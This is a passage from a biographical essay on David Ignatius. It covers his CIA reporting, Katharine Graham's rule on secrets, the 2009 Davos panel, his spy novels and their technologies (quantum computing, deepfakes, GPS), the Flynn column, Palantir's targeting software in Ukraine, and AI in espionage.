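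He also worried about drones. In a December 2010 column, quoted in Hot Air's *Why do we prefer drone strikes to enhanced interrogation?* (2010), he accepted Obama's limits on interrogation but argued that they had made the CIA so wary of trouble over prisoners that it was more inclined to kill suspects. He thought the drone attacks needed a clearer legal basis, and by 2013, in *Drones*, he wanted them to be a last resort. *Three Quick Comments on David Ignatius' Critique of Drones*, a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, complained that he went on about America's "addiction" to drones in "column after column".

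Most of these complaints are about competence, and the CIA's own operations officers shared several of them, so a columnist could criticize the agency for having too much bureaucracy without losing sources there. Ignatius's writing about torture is a better test of his independence. In 2006 he wrote the foreword to the American edition of *Enemy Combatant*, a memoir by Moazzam Begg, a former Guantánamo Bay prisoner.

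He gave his fullest statement on torture in the Aspen Institute's *On America, Torture Revelations and our Foreign Policy* in December 2014, after the Senate intelligence committee published its report on CIA interrogations. He said he had doubted that publishing the report was wise until he read it and decided that suppressing it would be "un-American". He said the CIA had been totally unprepared for the interrogations and bore a lot of the blame. But he thought the report was a case for the prosecution and was too easy on Congress, since the CIA had briefed congressional leaders in 2002. He also rejected the report's claim that torture never produces useful information. If that were true, he argued, banning torture would be easy, whereas a moral decision is one you make even though you may lose something by it.

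Goodman was therefore wrong to write that the abuses caused Ignatius "no concern". In the columns that Greenwald and Goodman attacked, Ignatius did side with the operations officers on whether anyone should answer for the abuses in court, and he largely relied on their arguments. Neither those columns nor the examples in his favor show how he usually treats the agency, because each set is a handful picked from the roughly one thousand columns he wrote in these years.

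Ignatius came close to answering his critics in the 2023 interview, when he said the hardest thing for a columnist like him was "the danger of writing for your sources". He meant not only trying to keep them happy, but also writing about the narrow issues they are thinking about and losing sight of what matters to everyone else. He also called it "heady" to be around powerful people, and said he struggled to remember that he should be an outsider and wasn't sure he always managed it. The 2009 columns fit this description rather well, since they have a great deal about officers' careers, morale and relations with foreign services, and very little about the prisoners.

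### Katharine Graham's rule

Ignatius says that when he learns a secret, he tells the CIA what he has, hears its case against publishing, and lets the editors decide. He traces this rule to Katharine Graham, who ran the Post's parent company.

Graham (1988) described the paper's policy in similar terms in *Secrecy and the Press*, a speech to a CIA audience. Graham said the Post always went to the responsible officials before it published. It did not want to endanger a life or print secrets that the Soviet Union or anyone else could use to damage American interests, but it believed the public had a right to know about bungling and illegitimate activity. In 1984 the paper learned that William Buckley, a hostage in Beirut, was the head of the CIA station there. It held the story until his death was confirmed, because the CIA's director warned that publishing it could get Buckley killed. Ignatius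 had left Ames's name out of his 1983 article for the same reason.

Another of Graham's examples came from Outlook, the section Ignatius was then editing. Two weeks before the speech, it had run an article by two freelancers about secret American aid to rebels in Cambodia. After talking to officials, the Post removed some details, including word-for-word quotations that might have helped someone break American codes.

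Graham also warned that governments invoked national security to avoid embarrassment, and that taking official explanations at face value was unwise. She called the government "the biggest leaker of all". Her rule works best when a reporter has something officials want to keep secret, but it gives much less protection when they want a story published, as with bin Laden's papers, because then they have no reason to object.

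In 1971 the Post obtained the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. Graham told her editors to publish, which became her most famous decision about secrets. According to American Heritage, the paper's lawyers and some of its business executives had tried to talk her out of it because they feared criminal prosecution, the loss of the company's television licenses, and damage to its first public sale of shares. Ignatius's father, Paul, then president of the Post, was among those who urged her to hold off. He and Graham did not get along, and she let him go after about two years in the job. David Ignatius has called this "a burr under the saddle" that helped to motivate him.

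### Davos, 2009

In January 2009 Ignatius moderated a panel on the war in Gaza at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, then Turkey's prime minister, spoke for about 12 minutes. Israel's president, Shimon Peres, replied with a heated defense of the war lasting about 25 minutes. Erdoğan demanded another minute, accused Peres of knowing well how to kill, and kept talking after the minute was up. Ignatius put an arm on Erdoğan's shoulder and repeatedly told him they were out of time and had to go to dinner. Erdoğan gathered his papers and walked out, saying he did not think he would come back to Davos.

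Ignatius wrote in Foreign Policy that April that feelings on both sides ran so high that he had no middle ground. He concluded that nobody could be seen as impartial between Israelis and Palestinians, and that the United States had the same problem as a mediator. He may be right, but Erdoğan had also complained about speaking time, which was the moderator's responsibility. Ignatius's Armenian ancestry made the quarrel more awkward. He says the Turks haven't forgotten it, though he still visits their embassy when he needs a Turkish view.

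### Three novels from the war on terror

Ignatius began *Body of Lies* (2007) in late 2004, after several years when he had preferred enjoying Paris to writing fiction. The idea came from a conversation with a senior CIA official about the agency's strategy against al-Qaeda. The official hoped to rely on Arab and Muslim intelligence services, and named a Jordanian when Ignatius asked whether they had any superstars. On his next visit to Amman, Ignatius asked the royal palace to let him meet the Jordanian, who became the model for Hani Salaam, the novel's head of Jordanian intelligence.

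The plot combines two real deceptions. In Operation Mincemeat during the Second World War, the British dressed a corpse as an officer, gave it false papers about an Allied landing in Greece, and floated it ashore in Spain for German intelligence to find. The Germans believed the papers, and the Allies landed in Sicily. In the novel, the CIA officer Roger Ferris prepares a corpse to pass as an invented colleague, "Harry Meeker", with papers meant to make a terrorist network believe that the CIA has an agent inside it. Ignatius took the idea of making terrorists distrust each other from Jordanian operations against Abu Nidal's Palestinian terrorist group, whose members became so suspicious that they started shooting each other.

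His admiration for the Jordanians is as obvious as anything Goodman found in the columns. He told Harper's how one of their officers had questioned the wife of a suicide bomber after the 2005 attacks on Amman hotels. The officer knew she had no children but kept calling her "Mother". With pictures of the carnage on a screen behind him, he asked how she could obey her husband before God, and she confessed. Ignatius offered this as proof that the service was good at getting information without beating people, and mentioned only in a parenthesis that human rights groups had reported beatings. He answered "I hope so" when people asked whether the CIA really ran deceptions like the ones in his book.

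Warner Bros. bought the film rights in 2006, before the novel was published, and the novel's title was changed from *Penetration*. Ridley Scott's film, starring Leonardo DiCaprio as Ferris and Russell Crowe as his boss, came out in 2008.

*The Increment* (2009) is about Iran's nuclear program. An Iranian scientist offers the CIA secrets through its website, and Harry Pappas, the officer in charge of Iran, fears that the White House will use them to justify an attack. Pappas lost a son in Iraq and does not want to help start another war, so he breaks the rules and turns to a friend in British intelligence without telling his superiors. Ignatius, who had supported the Iraq war, made Pappas the hero of the novel.

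*Bloodmoney* (2011) is set largely in Pakistan, where a professor whose family died in an American drone strike is behind the killing of officers from a secret CIA unit operating outside the usual controls. Ignatius had already written columns about the secret program that the CIA hid from Congress in 2009 and the drone attacks the year after. In the column on drones, he worried about their legal basis and what would happen to CIA officers when the political mood changed. The novel is about what the attacks do to survivors.

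## Hacking, quantum computers, satellites and AI, 2014 to 2026

In *The Quantum Spy Author David Ignatius on the Future of High-Tech Espionage* (2017), a WIRED interview, Ignatius told Garrett Graff that "the future of spy novels is the intersection of espionage and technology". He thought the old themes of penetration and deception were "going digital". Computers had already mattered in *The Bank of Fear*, but Warwick dates the real change to *The Director* in 2014. Each of Ignatius's four novels since 2014 deals with a different technology.

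On its page for the latest of them, *Phantom Orbit* (2025), W. W. Norton credits him with an "uncanny ability" to predict the next big national security headline. Dates are a rough check on this claim. A novel can take him two years or more, so the date he started matters as well as the publication date.

### Altered data and a quantum race

*The Director* appeared in June 2014. Graham Weber, a technology entrepreneur, becomes director of the CIA and learns in his first week that someone has hacked it. He puts the head of the agency's Information Operations Center in charge of hunting for a mole, both inside the CIA and among underground hackers. The hackers in the book want to alter data instead of stealing it, which would leave nobody sure which records to trust.

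Edward Snowden leaked the National Security Agency's secrets in June 2013, a year before the book came out. Ignatius had begun it in early 2012, according to the Aspen Institute's *David Ignatius Discusses "The Director," Hacking, Espionage, and More* (2014), so he picked the subject before Snowden made it famous. But WikiLeaks had already published a huge collection of American diplomatic cables in 2010, and Ignatius compared the novel to both leaks when he talked to Graff.

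*The Quantum Spy* followed on November 7, 2017, according to Leigh Bureau. In the novel, the United States and China are racing to build a quantum computer, and CIA officer Harris Chang pursues a suspected Chinese informant. Chang can't be sure whether the leaks he is investigating reveal real secrets or are false trails meant to deceive the Chinese.

The race matters because a quantum computer could break much of the encryption on the internet. That encryption relies on a problem that would take an ordinary computer far too long to solve: finding two large prime numbers when given only their product. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a quantum computer could find the primes quickly. An ordinary bit is either 0 or 1, but a quantum bit, or qubit, can be in a combination of both. Shor's method makes these combinations interfere so that wrong answers mostly cancel out, and a measurement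 then probably gives a number that leads to the primes.

The Washington Times (2018) praised the novel's explanation of the science and quoted its claim that the machine "would simultaneously explore every answer to a problem". This common simplification is rather misleading, because a measurement returns only one result, which would be random without quantum interference.

Heat or noise can destroy a qubit's state in an instant, so many designs keep qubits extremely cold. Ignatius went to Vancouver to see the machines of D-Wave, a company whose chips run at 11 to 15 thousandths of a degree above absolute zero. Its machines use quantum annealing, in which the qubits settle into a low-energy state that represents a good solution to an optimization problem. They cannot run Shor's method. Ignatius concluded that annealing wasn't quantum computing in the full sense but that experts dismissed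 it too easily.

Researchers told Ignatius they feared that code-breaking would take over quantum computing, which could also help design drugs. He learned that IARPA, which funds research for the intelligence agencies, prefers to keep its projects open, but that some become secret once they succeed. He told Graff that China was probably "close to" the American level and that serious progress would come within a decade, though he admitted he didn't really know. He doubted that either country could keep a quantum computer to itself for long, since the Soviet Union had soon caught up on the atomic bomb. In 2024 the US standards agency, NIST, published its first encryption standards designed to withstand a quantum computer.

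Ignatius found Chinese intelligence hard to research because little had been published about it. He eventually found a few people who knew the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service, and could describe its methods and personalities. While he was writing, Xi Jinping's anti-corruption campaign was removing some of the ministry's vice-ministers.

In January 2018, two months after the book came out, the FBI arrested Jerry Chun Shing Lee, a former CIA officer suspected of spying for China. Lee pleaded guilty the next year. The Aspen Institute reports that Ignatius hadn't expected to see his plot on the evening news, and that the arrest raised questions about ethnic identity and loyalty like those his characters face. This is probably the best single example supporting the publisher's claim, although Lee's case wasn't about quantum computing. The suspicion was also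 already public. Before the arrest, Ignatius told Graff that China had taken down the CIA's main operations there from about 2010 and that many people suspected a mole.

### Deepfakes and satellites

In *The Paladin* (2020), the CIA sends Michael Dunne to infiltrate an Italian news organization that it suspects of being a front for a foreign intelligence service. An American journalist runs it, which makes the operation illegal. When the story gets out, the agency lets Dunne take the blame. He goes to prison, and after his release he looks for the people who ruined him. The CIA's targets in this novel are reporters, or people who say they are, whereas the reporter in *A Firing Offense* drifts into working for the agency.

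The plot centers on deepfakes, which are false images, recordings or videos made with AI to pass as real. A common method of the time trained one network to reduce pictures of two people's faces to a description of expression and pose, and a separate network for each person to rebuild that person's face from the description. Feeding the first person's expressions into the second person's network produced a video of the second person doing things they had never done. In *The Paladin*, a review for Diplomatic Courier, Huminski considered this technology a far greater villain than the human one.

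Ignatius wrote about deepfakes after the technology had appeared but before some of its use in war. Internet users had coined the word "deepfake" in late 2017. In March 2022 hackers put out a fake video of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, telling his soldiers to surrender.

*Phantom Orbit* went on sale on May 7, 2024. Its hero, Ivan Volkov, is a poor student from Magnitogorsk, a ruined steel city in the Urals, who goes to Tsinghua University in Beijing because it offers him a scholarship. He meets Edith Ryan, an American graduate student who is working for the CIA. Decades later, after his son's death and Russia's invasion of Ukraine, he tries to warn the CIA about what he believes is a Russian-Chinese "kill switch" for GPS, the American satellite navigation system, but at first nobody wants to listen.

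A GPS satellite carries atomic clocks and broadcasts the time. A receiver works out how long the signal took to arrive and multiplies that by the speed of light to get its distance from the satellite. From about 20,000 kilometers up, the trip takes roughly 67 thousandths of a second. Suppose the satellite's clock is wrong by one microsecond, a millionth of a second:

300,000,000 meters per second × 0.000001 seconds = 300 meters

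The receiver's estimate of its distance from that satellite is now off by 300 meters. The receiver's own cheap clock may have a much larger error, but that error is the same for every satellite, so a receiver that picks up four of them can solve for it along with its three coordinates. It cannot remove an error in one satellite's clock this way. A good receiver with more satellites in view can detect that one is inconsistent with the others and exclude it. An attacker would therefore do better to corrupt many at once, and Volkov's kill switch is frightening because it threatens the whole system.

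Ignatius had a Russian visa and planned to visit Magnitogorsk, but Russia banned him after the invasion. He told Kalb (2024), in *Q&A with David Ignatius*, that he had to invent Volkov's world using the internet and his imagination. At home, he met two heads of the US Space Force and visited the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs America's spy satellites. He also talked to Elon Musk's satellite company and a dozen other space entrepreneurs.

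In February 2024, three months before Ignatius's twelfth novel was published, the chairman of the House Intelligence Committee demanded a briefing on a serious threat that turned out to involve Russian space weapons. Ignatius discussed it in an NPR interview, *'Washington Post' columnist David Ignatius releases 12th novel* (Iowa Public Radio). American intelligence had evidence that Russia had considered setting off a nuclear weapon in orbit, which would destroy everybody's satellites but hurt the United States most. He thought this far-fetched and expected Russia to find cleverer ways to disable satellites, as it does in his novel.

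So the book was well timed, but the United States had created the Space Force in 2019 because officials were already worried about war in space. Ignatius seems to be good at finding out what worries intelligence officers before most readers have heard of it, and the subject is often in the news by the time he finishes a novel about it.

### The Flynn column

Ignatius made his most consequential disclosure of these years in a column published on January 12, 2017, eight days before Donald Trump's first inauguration. In *Why did Obama dawdle on Russia's hacking?*, Ignatius (2017) asked four questions about Russia's interference in the 2016 election. In the third, he reported, citing "a senior U.S. government official", that Michael Flynn, Trump's choice for national security adviser, had phoned the Russian ambassador, Sergey Kislyak, several times on December 29. President Obama had expelled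 35 Russian officials that day in retaliation for the hacking. Ignatius asked whether Flynn had undercut the sanctions, but allowed that the contacts might have been a good thing if they had discouraged Russia from retaliating.

emptywheel's *David Ignatius' Curious Role in the Mike Flynn Story* (2017) identifies this as the first public mention of the December 29 calls. Trump was angry, and his incoming chief of staff told Flynn to "kill the story". Flynn had his deputy, K. T. McFarland, call Ignatius and deny that the calls had covered sanctions. The special counsel Robert Mueller later found that McFarland knew this was false. Ignatius added the denial to the column, along with the Trump team's claim that the calls came before the sanctions.

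The denial seems to have had some effect on Ignatius. On PBS before the inauguration, he discussed a call on December 28, the date the Trump team had given. But in a February column, which the Lawrence Journal-World ran as *Flynn gone; serious questions remain*, he again wrote that US officials had told him of a call on December 29.

Before the column appeared, the FBI was already investigating Flynn and knew what he had said to Kislyak. But the column made Flynn account for the calls in public, and Vice President-elect Mike Pence repeated Flynn's false account on television. Flynn gave FBI agents much the same account later that month. He resigned in February after the Post reported that he had discussed sanctions, and in December he pleaded guilty to lying to the FBI. Trump pardoned him in 2020. Baker (2020), in *The Cyberlaw Podcast*, called the column's role in the investigation "surprisingly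 important", which seems fair.

The official who told Ignatius about the calls revealed information the government got by eavesdropping on an ambassador. Nobody has publicly identified the official, so readers still can't judge the motive, much as they couldn't with the leak of bin Laden's papers.

Ignatius won a 2018 George Polk Award for his columns on Jamal Khashoggi, a Saudi journalist and Post contributor whom Saudi agents murdered in Istanbul that October. In September 2023 he called on President Biden not to run again, and Biden withdrew ten months later.

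### The algorithm war

In December 2022 Ignatius went to Kyiv to see what he calls the algorithm war, in which software combines data from many sensors to find and choose targets. His article *How the Algorithm Tipped the Balance in Ukraine* describes two Ukrainian officers looking at a digital map of the Bakhmut front on a laptop. The software came from Palantir, an American data company that got its start working with the CIA. One click brought up thermal images of artillery fire, and another brought up a photograph a Ukrainian spy had taken of a Russian tank through a picket fence.

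In a working command post, an officer could then choose a missile, gun or drone to attack the tank. A drone would check the result, and the damage report would go back into the system to improve its predictions. Most of the targeting data came from commercial satellites, and Palantir estimated about 40 of them passed over the Kherson area every 24 hours. NATO advisers outside Ukraine ran a larger version that could also use classified intelligence, and sent Ukraine the locations of Russian forces, though people still chose the targets.

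Ignatius wrote that with these systems helping brave soldiers, the Russians "probably cannot win this war". His evidence for this was rather thin. Palantir had arranged the demonstration he saw, with its chief executive's approval, and most of the people he quoted on the technology made it, used it or had backed it. He did mention the company's critics, who accuse it of helping governments violate privacy.

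Ignatius was more wary in the second part of the report, *A "Good" War Gave the Algorithm Its Opening, But Dangers Lurk*. He recalled that protests by Google engineers in 2018 had led the company to withdraw from Project Maven, a Pentagon program to recognize targets in drone images. He worried that similar software could help an authoritarian government control its people, and that Musk could cut off the Starlink satellite service that connected Ukraine's soldiers.

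The war was still going on in November 2026. Russia had not won, but the technical lead Ignatius described had not decided the war either. By the time *Phantom Orbit* came out, he was telling NPR that the Russians were "pretty fast learners" and used satellites much better than they had a year earlier. *Ukraine's Drone War*, Kasapoğlu's 2026 report for the Hudson Institute, describes drone fighting that has sped up and now happens "at machine speed".

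Ignatius's worry about private companies has held up better than his forecast. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) points out that Palantir built its software for speed, flexibility and investors' returns rather than for a state's security needs. In November 2026 Musk publicly accused Zelensky of wanting to use the commercial Starlink system for offensive action.

### AI, spies and China

On July 10, 2025, Ignatius applied the same argument to espionage in *How the spy game will work when there's no place to hide*. He claimed that cameras, phones and permanent records had destroyed both a spy's cover and the old techniques for avoiding surveillance (Ignatius, 2025). In one excellent example, the CIA gave a network of agents in the Middle East phones to turn on only when they had a message to send. The local security service found the network by writing an algorithm to look for rarely used phones.

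Another example came from Mike Yeagley, a data scientist who bought cheap advertising data on Syrian phones in 2016. He looked for phones that had also spent time near Fort Bragg in North Carolina, where secret American special operations forces are based. A cluster of them turned up at an abandoned cement plant in Syria, the hidden headquarters of the American campaign against the Islamic State. When Ignatius visited the plant as a reporter, he could not walk more than 50 yards without an escort.

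The column drew on earlier investigations by Yahoo News and Reuters for its account of the disaster behind *The Quantum Spy*. The CIA had communicated with its agents through websites that looked like hobby or news pages, and one exposed site could reveal many others. Iran worked this out around 2010, and China soon did the same. Ignatius had mentioned talk of a mole in 2017, but in the column he blamed bad technology.

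He was less careful with a system called FarSight, which identifies people by their walk, body and face. A study found it 83 percent accurate at verifying a person from up to 1,000 meters away. Verifying means checking whether someone is a particular person, which is much easier than finding one spy in a crowd. A system that wrongly matched one stranger in a hundred would raise 10,000 false alarms in a city of a million.

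Ignatius had looked at nearly a dozen start-ups, most of them founded by former CIA or military officers. One founder, Aaron Brown, imagines a "Case Officer in a Box", an AI model on a portable device that could question a source in any language. Cooper Wimmer, a former CIA recruiter, replied that nobody would trust a bot with their life, and Brown agreed that recruiting a spy will probably always take a human. Ignatius still concluded that human spies in the field will become rare. Many of his sources had something to sell to an agency that felt out of date, though he warned that some of their companies would fail.

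In March 2026, the CIA's journal published a reply of sorts. In *Espionage in Our AI Future*, Mulligan (2026) cited Ignatius as someone who thinks technology threatens human intelligence as a whole, and argued that AI will make human intelligence more important. Mulligan, a RAND researcher and former case officer, has his own loyalties. He and Ignatius may disagree less than it seems. Ignatius expects the CIA to reserve face-to-face spying for information worth risking lives for, and such spying can become both rarer and more valuable. But they disagree about how much of the CIA's work should still depend on it.

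In Walker & Dunlop's *Navigating a New Global Reality with David Ignatius* (2026), a webcast from January, Ignatius said that many current trends mainly benefited China, and worried that Trump was weakening America's alliances. On May 21, after Trump met Xi in Beijing, Ignatius wrote that China "isn't as strong as it appeared in Beijing, and America isn't as weak". These views are compatible, since a country can be gaining ground while still behind. *The Washington Post's David Ignatius Underestimates Xi Jinping* (2026), a hostile essay, accused him of clinging to the idea that America is the leading military and economic power when it is losing influence.

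In March 2026, the national security news site The Cipher Brief gave Ignatius its Impact in Journalism Award. In an interview marking the award, he argued that original reporting still matters when AI can generate analysis. On November 19, 2026, the Post published his column on how diplomacy over Ukraine was losing a race against drones.

His next novel is about the CIA and the Ministry of State Security. He told Kalb in 2024 that he was expanding *The Tao of Deception*, a 25,000-word story that the Post had serialized in four parts the summer before. He also said he planned to do the same with a story about Russian intelligence operations in the United States. In November 2025 he was still working on the China novel, which would be his thirteenth. It does not seem to have appeared yet.
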